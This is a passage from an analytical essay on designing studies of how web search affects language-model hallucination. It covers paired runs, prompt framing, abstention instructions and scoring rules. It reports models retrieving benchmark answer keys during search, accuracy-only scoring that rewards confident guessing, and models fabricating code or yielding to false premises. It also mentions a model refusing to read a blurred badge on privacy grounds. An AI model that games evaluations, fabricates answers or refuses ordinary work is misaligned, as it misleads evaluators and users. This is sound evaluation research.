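The estimate is wrong if offering the tool also changes the model's answers to questions it doesn't search. Suppose the tool's description made the model more cautious and turned 8 wrong answers among the 160 unsearched questions into abstentions. Search would then account for only 52 of the 60 avoided errors, or 21.7 points. The formula gives an impossible result for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose accuracy fell by 76 points while it called the tool in 7.8% of trials. Dividing the drop by the call rate gives a loss of 974 points.

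### Selective searching in *Look It Up*

Kale's study shows both the bias and the adjustment in real data. He published it in November 2025 and later revised it with runs from August 2026. It covers two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, each using its provider's built-in web search. The models could search at most twice per question, and the prompt did not encourage them to search.

The static part has 783 questions about dated facts from before the models' training cut-offs, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Every model answered them with and without search. The dynamic part has 288 questions about current facts that changed after the cut-offs, such as who now runs a company. The models answered these only with search available, so the dynamic part measures how well search works when a model needs it, but not how much search changes the results.

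| Model | Static, no search | Static, search offered | Dynamic, search offered | Calibration error on static questions, without and with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 0.10, 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 0.10, 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 0.14, 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 0.08, 0.21 |

The percentages are accuracies. Kale scored answers by matching them against a key, so abstentions count as incorrect, just like wrong answers. The gains therefore don't show how much search reduced hallucination.

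The models were not very selective about when to search. Haiku searched on 87% of the static questions, which it could in principle have answered from memory, and on 91% of the dynamic ones, which it could not. The four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the dynamic questions. Whenever a model answered a dynamic question without searching, its answer was wrong.

On the static questions, accuracy was highest where a model did not search and lowest where it searched twice. These are different sets of questions, so the pattern doesn't show that unnecessary searches can do harm, though Kale takes it as a sign that they can. Haiku was right on 74.2% of the 681 questions it searched and 78.6% of the 102 it didn't, but in the baseline run it had answered only 35.7% of those 681 correctly. Search corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right ones wrong, for a gain of 38.5 points.

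The division gives nearly the same figure. Offering search raised Haiku's overall accuracy by 33.3 points, and dividing by 0.87 gives 38.3. The assumption holds here because Haiku answered about 81 of the 102 unsearched questions correctly in the baseline run and 80 when search was available. Researchers with a paired study and a complete log can check this and calculate the gain on searched questions directly. The division is mainly useful to readers of a study that reports only overall rates and how often the model searched.

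This exercise works only for Haiku. For the other three models, Kale's published counts imply more correct answers on unsearched questions than there were unsearched questions, so at least some of those counts must be wrong.

Kale asked each model to state its confidence in every answer as a number from 0 to 1. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence. It rose for every model when search was available, and Kale concludes that search made the models overconfident. That cannot be the full explanation if the figures cover all the static questions. GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time with search, so claiming complete certainty every time would have given it a calibration error of only 0.093, below the reported 0.17. It must therefore have stated too little confidence in some of its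 correct answers. The figures suggest that search can raise or lower a model's stated confidence.

Kale also tried a version of the pasted-text run on the dynamic questions. A program searched Google for every question, and the model summarised the top two results and then answered from that summary without its own search tool. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. GPT-5-mini gained 19 points, from 68.4% to 87.8%. About half of that gain could come from searching every time, because GPT-5-mini had skipped the search on 12.5% of the questions. The rest may reflect a better search engine or better queries, but this comparison cannot separate the two.

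### What can go wrong during the runs

A model with a search tool can find the test questions and their answers online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens with medical exam questions, which many study websites reproduce. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch found pages containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions in one widely copied set, and answered 95% of those questions correctly.

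Finding the answer key does not always change the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, evidently because it could already answer most of the questions.

Wang and colleagues put the score inflation at up to 4%. That figure seems to come from a set of 149 hard science questions, on which Tongyi scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions where its search results showed no trace of a benchmark. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The team detected an explicit answer in the search results for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to the overall score.

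A study that drops leaked questions should drop them from both runs to preserve the pairing. But a leak can only occur on a question that the model searched, so dropping leaks leaves a larger share of questions the model didn't search. Blocking the pages that leaked answers and asking those questions again avoids this. Which pages to block depends on the search tool. Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the 100 exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

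Web pages also change, so no one can repeat a live search exactly. Kale ran his models between 15 and 20 August 2026 and confirmed the answer key on 23 August, which left little time for anything to change in between. Saving the text of every page the model opens at least lets someone check doubtful cases later.

Using a saved collection of documents removes the problem. Xie and colleagues mostly used a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. Six models answered 71.4% of answerable questions correctly with the saved copy, compared with 72.3% when they searched the live web. For questions like these, models lose little accuracy with a saved copy, but testing with one doesn't measure how well a commercial search product works.

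Failed calls can make a tool look safer than it is if the scoring program records the empty reply from a timed-out request as an abstention, which counts as a safe output. Suppose that 20 of the 30 abstentions in the constructed tool-augmented run were timeouts. The reported rate is 27.5%, but if the model would have answered all 20 wrongly, the true rate is 130 out of 400, or 32.5%. The benefit of search is then between 10 and 15 percentage points.

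Bronder never recoded a failed trial as an abstention, and where trials were missing he also calculated the result least favourable to his hypothesis. A study can retry failed requests instead, provided it follows the same rule in both runs. But if a search fails within an otherwise complete reply, the answer belongs in the results, because the model still answered the question with the tool it had. Removing that answer would hide one of the tool's shortcomings.

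In a conversation with several turns, the baseline and tool-augmented runs share only the first prompt, because the second question follows different earlier messages in each run. Paturi and colleagues found that a single earlier tool call, made on a question that needed it, changed many later answers. Of 1,056 answers that the models had lost when an unneeded tool became available, they recovered 410 after such a call, but they lost 232 others that they had previously kept.

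Earlier questions can also make a model more likely to guess. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended with the same question. The model became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its likelihood of abstaining held steady or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones.

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for every question. If the study is about longer conversations, the researcher can write the earlier turns in advance and use them in both runs, which isolates the tool's effect on the final answer. Letting each conversation develop freely is closer to real use, but a search in the first turn may then affect the fifth answer, so the researcher has to compare whole conversations.

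## How the wording of the prompt changes the rate

Using the same wording in both runs makes the comparison fair, but the result can still depend on the wording chosen. The framing of a question is the wording around it, such as an instruction to cite sources, be brief or admit ignorance. A framing can greatly lower the hallucination rate when the model answers from memory but barely lower it when the model can search, so the same tool can look useful under one framing and nearly useless under another.

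### Better answers or fewer answers

The wording of a prompt can change the model's answer, for instance by leading the model to run a search it would otherwise have skipped. It can also make the model less likely to state its best guess without changing that guess, which turns wrong answers into abstentions. Both effects lower the hallucination rate across all questions, but only the first can give the user more correct answers.

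The researcher can usually tell which has happened from the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If 50 wrong answers disappear and 50 abstentions appear while the number of correct answers stays the same, the framing has probably changed only how often the model answers. To check, the researcher can repeat the declined questions in new conversations and ask for a best guess. If the guesses match the model's answers under neutral wording, the framing didn't change them. In the run with the tool, the researcher can also check the log to see whether the framing changed the search queries or the pages returned.

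Wording can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) describes experiments that try to induce such errors with simulated personas, deliberate typos and even instructions to be truthful. Missing knowledge does not cause these errors, so it is unclear how much a search tool would help.

### Allowing "I don't know"

Telling a model that it may abstain mostly changes how often it answers. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the effect of one such instruction on three small open-weight models, which answered questions from five supplied passages. The basic prompt told them to use only the passages. A second version also told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

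For some questions, Setiawan altered a passage to support a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a song, for example, Setiawan changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" in the passage.

| Passages supplied | Questions answered, basic prompt | Questions answered, abstention rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer included | 91.7% | 79.3% |
| One passage altered to support a wrong answer | 58.2% | 41.6% |

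With sound passages, the rule turned 378 answers into abstentions. Of these, 54.2% had been wrong and 45.8% correct, so the rule removed about 205 wrong answers and about 173 correct ones. Under the basic prompt, about 43% of all answers did not exactly match the answer key, so the rule was only a little better at removing wrong answers than abstaining at random would have been.

The rule gave limited protection against the altered passages. The models still answered 41.6% of those questions, and 63% of the answers repeated the planted falsehood. Under the rule, the models judge whether the passages contain enough information to answer, and a fluent false passage meets that condition. Telling the models to reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient before answering lowered the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

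The same rule affected the models very differently. On one of the two question sets, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered from altered passages 81.7% of the time under the basic prompt, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so 82.7% of the time. Adding the rule lowered Phi-4-mini's rate to 43.1% but Llama's only to 74.3%. Testing the models with just one of the prompts would not have shown how differently they respond to the rule.

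Setiawan's basic prompt already listed "abstain" as an option in its required reply format, so the rule might have had a larger effect if the basic prompt had not mentioned abstention. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and did not choose their own searches, so the figures may not apply to a large model with a search tool.

### Pressing for an answer

The most direct experiments on pressure use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 images in which the detail the prompt asks for is missing or illegible, such as a badge with a blurred name, so any specific answer is a hallucination. They paired each image with five prompts, ranging from "Is the name clearly visible in this image?" to an order to supply the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Human annotators labelled the outputs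 of three models.

All three models hallucinated far more at the second level of pressure than at the first. However, the first prompt is a yes-or-no question and the second asks the model to transcribe the name, so the increase reflects a change of task as well as tone. The second to fifth prompts are easier to compare because they all ask for a transcription. Across those levels, the rates sometimes rose and sometimes fell. MiniCPM-V 2.6, for example, hallucinated less under the harshest prompt than under the one before it.

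Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language can trigger refusals that models learned in safety training. In one of their examples, a model ordered to give the name on a badge replied that disclosing it might compromise privacy. That reply counts as safe, although the model did not recognise that the name was unreadable.

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, extended the experiment to 800 images and nine models and used fixed rules to label the outputs. Between the mildest and the strongest prompt, the hallucination rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. The rate for InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level. The rate for Google's Gemma-4-E4B rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle level, then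 fell to 0.1% at the strongest.

The prompts here also differed in more than tone. A quarter of the images lacked an object that the scene suggested, such as a microphone at a podium. For these images, the strongest prompt included an instruction to mark the object as present unless the model was completely certain it was absent. A model that obeys is following a different rule for uncertain cases rather than giving way to an insistent tone.

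The published figures also call for some caution. Jiang and colleagues list an average rate of 2.05% for Gemma across the five levels, but a rate of 13.5% at one level would make the average at least 2.7%, even if the rates at the other four were zero.

A cleaner test would vary the pressure in the prompt but keep the task, the permitted replies and the rule for uncertain cases the same. For a text question, the researcher could compare "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" with "I need this right now. Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" and allow the model to abstain in both cases.

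### Building in a false premise

A prompt can also push a model to answer by assuming that an answer exists. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests, such as using an unpublished software package. The models wrote made-up code in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. When a request named the non-existent package dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models complied.

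The team used ten framings for the requests, including a quick question, a deadline and an instruction from a manager. The hallucination rate was 21 points higher when a request was worded as routine work than when it was worded as a question. However, each framing had its own set of about 27 requests, so the requests differed as well as the wording.

Some of those requests were much harder to see through than others. Dasu and colleagues report that the choice of request explains 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. A rough calculation from the 34% suggests that the highest and lowest of ten groups of 27 would typically differ by about 17 points by chance alone. If the 21-point gap is between the two most extreme framings, chance in assigning the requests could explain most of it. Testing every request in every framing would show whether it does.

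The user's apparent confidence in a false claim also affects the rate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 models on the same kinds of myths and conspiracy theories in tentative wording ("Could it be true that...") and confident wording ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten models were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%.

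Part of that effect may come from what the user asks for. All of the tentative templates ask whether the claim is right, while most of the very confident ones state it and add a remark such as "That's so cool!" A model may be less likely to correct a claim it hasn't been asked to check.

Newer models may still have this problem. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a question before replying, were better at debunking explicit false claims but had no significant advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises.

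A search tool can improve a model's answers to sound questions and worsen its answers to questions with a false premise. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on pairs of similar questions, such as "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" and "How many eggs do tigers lay?" A model passes a false-premise question if it declines to answer or points out the problem.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
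|---|---|---|
| Sound questions answered correctly | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| False-premise questions handled correctly | 69.6% | 60.7% |

Much of the harm on the false-premise questions comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The average for the other eight fell only from 67.8% to 64.1%, and two of them, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, improved slightly. The tool still has opposite effects on the two kinds of question, and a single rate for the whole set would hide this.

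### Asking for brevity

In Giskard's benchmark, Le Jeune and colleagues also compared neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with instructions to be brief. The questions were based largely on satirical news. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins an election. No country had such a plan, but one model described a secret agreement with Italy in detail. Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%.

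Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes this to the length of a rebuttal. Correcting a false premise means naming it, explaining the mistake and giving accurate information, whereas going along with it takes a few words. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A study could do so by asking for a short answer and telling the model that "the premise is false" is an acceptable reply.

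Sensitivity to one framing does not predict sensitivity to another. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly worse when told to be brief but showed no significant change when the user sounded confident. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini showed the reverse. A researcher who tested only one of these framings would have got the wrong idea of which model was more robust.

The brevity result may not apply to ordinary questions with sound premises, where a short reply makes fewer claims that could be false. An instruction to be brief could therefore raise the hallucination rate on one set of questions and lower it on another.

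In a study of search, asking for a one-sentence answer in both runs keeps the number of claims similar. But it also gives the model less room to challenge a false premise, so questions with false premises are better run separately, without the length limit.

### Demanding citations and telling the model when to search

If the prompt requires citations, each answer also claims that the cited source exists and supports it. A model without search has to recall the source from memory, while a model with search can copy it from the results. Requiring citations will therefore probably add more errors to the baseline run than to the run with search.

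Suppose the model in the constructed example has to cite a source for every answer, and a correct answer with an invented source counts as a hallucination. If the model invents sources for 50 correct answers from memory and 10 with search, the rate rises from 42.5% to 55% from memory and from 27.5% to 30% with search. The apparent benefit of search grows from 15 points to 25, although the answers themselves are the same. Scoring answers and citations separately would show that the extra ten points come from the citations.

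Requiring citations can also change the answers, because a model that has to cite a source may search more often or decline to answer when it can't provide one. Fan and colleagues required citations both with and without search, so their results show the effect of search when citations are compulsory. To measure the effect of the requirement, a researcher would also have to run the same questions without it.

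Instructions about when to search, such as "search before every answer" or "search only if you are unsure", change which questions the model searches on. In the constructed example, the model searched on 60% of questions, and searching lowered the error rate on those by 25 percentage points. If an instruction raised that share to 80% and the extra searches helped as much, the overall reduction in the error rate would grow from 15 to 20 points. The increase would probably be smaller, since the added questions are likely to be ones the model could already answer without searching.

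The model has no search tool in the baseline run, so an instruction to search may cause it to abstain or fabricate a search. The simplest solution is to treat the instruction as part of the tool and include it only in the tool-augmented run. Researchers should then report that they measured the combined effect of the tool and the instruction. A second tool-augmented run without the instruction shows how much of the benefit depends on it.

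### Crossing the framing with the tool

To find out whether a tool's effect depends on the framing, the researcher uses a crossed design, running every framing with and without the tool on the same questions. Suppose the model also gets the 400 constructed questions with two more wordings, one that invites it to abstain when unsure and one that forbids it to abstain. In the last row of the table, one in ten of the model's forced guesses is assumed to be right.

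| Framing | Wrong without search | Wrong with search | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 170 (42.5%) | 110 (27.5%) | 15 points |
| Abstention invited | 120 (30.0%) | 100 (25.0%) | 5 points |
| Abstention forbidden | 224 (56.0%) | 137 (34.3%) | about 22 points |

The model, questions and search tool are the same in every row. Inviting abstention removes 50 errors when the model answers from memory but only 10 when it can search, because search has already corrected many of the low-confidence answers. Some of the remaining errors may also come from misleading pages, and Setiawan's abstention rule gave limited protection against those.

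Developers often change the prompt and add a tool at the same time. Here, going from neutral wording without search to cautious wording with search lowers the rate by 17.5 points, from 42.5% to 25%. If search is added first, it accounts for 15 of those points and the wording for 2.5. If the wording is changed first, the wording accounts for 12.5 and search for 5. No single split is correct, because the two changes prevent some of the same errors.

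The amount by which the framing alters the tool's effect is a difference between two differences:

(42.5 − 27.5) − (30.0 − 25.0) = 10 points

This figure combines the random error of four rates, so it takes more questions to estimate than either effect alone.

Search can add more correct answers under a cautious wording than under a neutral one, even when it lowers the hallucination rate less. Suppose the model gives 150 correct answers from memory and 256 with search under the cautious wording, compared with 170 and 260 under the neutral one. Search then adds 106 correct answers under the cautious wording and 90 under the neutral one. The hallucination rate falls less under the cautious wording because many of the new correct answers replace abstentions, which weren't counted as hallucinations. The crossed table should therefore include accuracy and abstentions as well as the hallucination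 rate.

### Several paraphrases or one realistic prompt

The exact words can matter even within one framing. "Answer only if you are sure" and "It is fine to say you don't know" both invite abstention, but a model may abstain more often under one than the other. A study that uses only one sentence for each framing can't separate the effect of the framing from the effect of that sentence's wording.

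The remedy is to write several paraphrases for each framing and finalize them before the first run. Le Jeune and colleagues did this with four neutral templates and four brief ones. It also helps to check that the paraphrases have the intended tone, as *HACK* did by asking annotators to rate how neutral its prompts were.

Suppose the constructed example has five neutral paraphrases, each used for all 400 questions with and without search.

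| Paraphrase | Without search | With search | Effect of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.0% | 26.0% | 13 points |
| B | 41.0% | 29.0% | 12 points |
| C | 42.0% | 27.0% | 15 points |
| D | 44.0% | 28.0% | 16 points |
| E | 46.5% | 27.5% | 19 points |
| Mean | 42.5% | 27.5% | 15 points |

The researcher should report the mean effect of 15 points together with its range, 12 to 19. A researcher who tried all five paraphrases and reported only the largest effect would have claimed 19 points, so the paraphrases need to be fixed in advance. Some of the spread is ordinary variation between runs, which the researcher can measure by running one paraphrase several times. Only the spread beyond that comes from the wording.

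Testing 400 questions with three framings and five paraphrases of each, both with and without search, would require 12,000 responses. A smaller design randomly chooses one paraphrase per framing for each question and uses it both with and without search. This requires only 2,400 responses and still compares each question with itself, but it estimates the differences between paraphrases less precisely.

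*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a review of 91 papers on hallucination in text, records whether each paper tested the effect of varying the prompt, and several did not.

One objection to averaging the rate over artificial prompts is that a single realistic prompt is more informative. A company whose customer-service chatbot always runs with the same instructions has little reason to care how the model behaves under five others. If the chatbot's instructions ask for short answers, customers experience the hallucination rate for short answers. An average over paraphrases that nobody uses doesn't describe any actual product, and an odd or hostile wording could distort it.

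The objection holds for the instructions a company controls, and a study for one product should use them unchanged. It is weaker for the part of the prompt that users write. Customers phrase the same question tentatively, confidently or in a hurry, and Giskard's results suggest this can change how often a model corrects a false claim. Paraphrases from real user messages would be varied and realistic. Companies also rewrite their instructions, and a result from one version may not hold for the next.

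A study that makes a general claim about a model or search tool needs to test several prompt wordings, because its readers will use their own prompts. It can still report the result for the most realistic prompt first and then show how much the results for the other prompts differ.

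## Classifying hedged, partial and declined answers

Prompts that invite answers such as "I don't know" produce more replies that are neither clearly right nor wrong. The rule for labelling these replies can change the reported hallucination rate as much as adding a search tool does. In the constructed example, the rule also determines whether search appears to raise or lower the hallucination rate among non-correct responses.

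### Six replies that are hard to label

Each reply below responds to the question "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?", except the clarification request, which responds to "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize?"

| Kind of reply | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged and wrong | "Possibly Haruki Murakami." | The name is wrong, but the model doesn't state it as fact |
| Hedged and right | "I think it was Jon Fosse." | Nothing is false, but the user may not trust it |
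| Disclaimer, then invented detail | "My information may be out of date. Haruki Murakami won it and gave his lecture on 7 December." | It is unclear how far the disclaimer reaches |
| Partly right | "Jon Fosse, the Swedish novelist." | Fosse is Norwegian |
| Clarification request | "Do you mean the prize for literature or for peace?" | There is no answer to check |
| Failed search, then a guess | "I searched and found nothing, but my guess is Haruki Murakami." | One claim concerns the search and another the prize |

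A workable rule is that a hedge covers only the claim in its own sentence. A disclaimer at the top of a reply could apply to everything after it, but the reader still sees the names and dates that follow stated as fact. If the disclaimer covered those claims, a model could open every reply with the same one, and anything it made up afterward would count as hedged.

Benchmarks differ in how they classify partly right answers. AA-Omniscience gives them their own label and counts them only in the denominator of its hallucination rate. In *HalluScore*, which covers 17 models and 827 questions in Arabic, annotators mark a right answer with a false detail as "no hallucination" and copy out the false passage. The results table lists these partial hallucinations at 0.00% to 0.04%. A single response out of 827 would be 0.12%, so the figures are presumably proportions, meaning 0% to 4% of responses.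 Counting partial hallucinations as hallucinations would raise the factual hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4 from 33% to about 36%, and that of GPT-5 from 25% to about 26%.

The increase is small partly because the prompt asked for short answers without details. A search tool may lead a model to write more, and then the comparison depends on how false details are counted. Suppose that, in the constructed example, a false detail appears in 5 of the 170 right answers from memory and in 20 of the 260 right answers with search. If those answers count as hallucinations, the rate is 43.8% without search and 32.5% with it, so the benefit of search falls from 15 percentage points to about 11.

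In the failed-search reply, graders should check the guess separately from the claim about the search. They can use the log to see whether the model searched and what the search returned. The model has no search tool in the baseline run, so "I searched and found nothing" is false there whether or not the guess is correct.

### Judging the content or the wording

A content rule ignores hedges and classifies any reply that commits to a false answer as unsafe, whether the model wrote "definitely Murakami" or "possibly Murakami". Sadi and colleagues score answers this way, including replies that offer several candidates. The rule is hard to game because adding "I think" to every sentence doesn't change the score. It also suits uses in which someone copies the name into a document without the hedge.

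The drawback is that an honest guess gets the same label as a confident fabrication. In *GPT-5.5*, a Hacker News thread about the April 2026 launch of that OpenAI model, one user complained that its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. An OpenAI employee replied that the test records only whether a model attempted an answer, and gives no real credit for hedging such as "I think it's X, but to be honest I'm not sure."

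The employee is right about the scoring, but hedging is unlikely to explain the gap. For GPT-5.5's rate to fall from 86% to 36%, 58% of its wrong answers would have to be hedged. In Sadi and colleagues' data, about a quarter of wrong answers were hedged, and excluding that share would leave GPT-5.5 at roughly 65%. The test's prompt also tells models to answer only if they are confident, so a hedged guess goes against the instructions.

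The employee had a stronger point about accuracy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives the model's accuracy as 57%, the highest of any model at the time. Combined with the 86%, this means GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

Under a wording rule, a wrong answer doesn't count as a hallucination if the reply clearly marks it as uncertain. HalluScore's guidelines use this rule, but they class a false answer introduced by "many people believe" as a hallucination. They give no reason for the distinction. One justification is that the phrase describes other people's opinion without marking the model's own answer as uncertain.

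The wording rule credits a model for warning its user but does not penalize hedging, so a model that put "possibly" in front of every answer would have a hallucination rate of zero and the same accuracy as before. Annotators also have to decide which words count as hedges. Sadi and colleagues, for instance, count "might" but not "likely".

A graded score avoids the all-or-nothing choice by penalising a hedged error less than a plain one. The penalties are difficult to choose, and it helps to work out what behaviour they would reward.

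### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this scheme. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so the scheme favours versions that guess.

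The team, most of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench has a judge score replies out of ten. A fair reply that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user, which could well include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

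p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because the expected score is then 0.2.

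Even a tiny penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA without telling them how their answers would be scored.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and 56 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a declined answer earns zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above 4.6/56, or about 0.08 points.

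Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, so that the model has a basis for deciding when to guess. When the prompt gave credit only for right answers, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the original test came from declining to guess. Those abstentions were sensible, since answering nearly everything added 5.8 right answers and 55.9 wrong ones per hundred questions.

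Stating a penalty doesn't ensure that models answer cautiously enough. The team also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The team acknowledges that users rarely state a penalty, so such a test shows whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but is weaker evidence of its ordinary behaviour. In a study of search, a stated penalty is part of the framing and belongs in the runs both with and without search.

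Subtracting wrong answers from right ones can also reveal harm that accuracy misses. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave Llama 3.1 8B supporting facts that contained a planted error, on questions it could answer correctly from memory. The model answered 19.9% of the questions wrong without AdaCAD, a technique that increases the influence of supplied text on the model's choice of words, and 69.7% wrong with it. Accuracy stayed between 11% and 13% because the technique mostly turned abstentions into wrong answers.

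### Setting the charges in a graded score

The scheme in Kalai and colleagues' experiments has no place for "I would guess", which they list as work still to do. Extending the same arithmetic to hedged answers is straightforward. Suppose the scores are:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct but hedged | 0.5 |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Wrong but hedged | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −3 |

The model then scores best by declining when its chance of being right is below 50%, hedging when it is between 50% and about 83%, and answering plainly when it is higher. At 80%, for example, a plain answer has an expected score of 0.2 and a hedged one 0.3. Always hedging is no longer the best strategy, because a hedged right answer scores half a point less than a plain one.

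The result depends on the points assigned to each type of answer. With this scheme, the constructed example averages −0.56 per question in the baseline run and 0.16 with search, a gain of 0.72. If a plain wrong answer lost only 1 point, the gain would be 0.37. People would reasonably choose different penalties for different uses, so a report should list the points beside any graded score.

Asking the model for a numerical confidence removes the need to interpret hedges. The Brier score, a common scoring method, is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, and the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's true chance of being right.

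Unequal rewards break that property. In Pham and Tran's version, a true and useful claim can earn twice what a false one can lose, so the best confidence to state for a claim with a 50% chance of being true is 67%. Any confidence score also has to be reported alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier penalty would also be zero.

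Numerical confidence has another drawback for measuring hallucination in normal use, because most users don't ask for a number and see only any hedges the model adds unprompted.

### How well hedge words track errors

The case for a wording rule is stronger if hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. Sadi and colleagues tested this on answers that Nemotron 3 Super, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two versions of Gemma gave to the study's complete and incomplete questions. The raters coded each answer's wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

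The published percentages imply these counts for both forms of the questions together:

| Wording | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers are more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones, but most errors (75.3%) are in answers without a hedge. Discarding every hedged answer would remove 128 errors and 72 right answers, and two in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

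Sadi and colleagues summarise the strength of the signal as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more doubtful wording than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In these data, only the wrong answer has a hedge in about 22% of such pairs, only the right answer has one in 8%, and the other 70% are ties. Adding half the ties to the 22% gives 0.57, and using all three levels of wording gives the published 0.56.

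The models' wording was also a poor guide to whether they had enough information. Among cases where a model answered both the complete and incomplete forms of a question, removing the key reference turned 97 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained a hedge only slightly more often than wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that chance could explain. The models stated what they were assuming or noted that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

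Some models hedge much more than others, so the labelling rule can change which model looks better. Across both forms of the questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B got 102 of its 236 attempted answers wrong (43%) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super got 97 of 232 wrong (42%). Gemma hedged 40 of its wrong answers and Nemotron hedged 17. Under a wording rule, which would not count those hedged answers as wrong, Gemma's rate would fall to 26% and Nemotron's to 34%.

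Sadi and colleagues cite other research that supports this. They describe *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) as showing that a model's expressions of doubt do not consistently match its accuracy, and they cite work by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) in which users relied on the confidence a model expressed. A badly placed hedge can therefore make a right answer look doubtful or make the unhedged answers around it look reliable.

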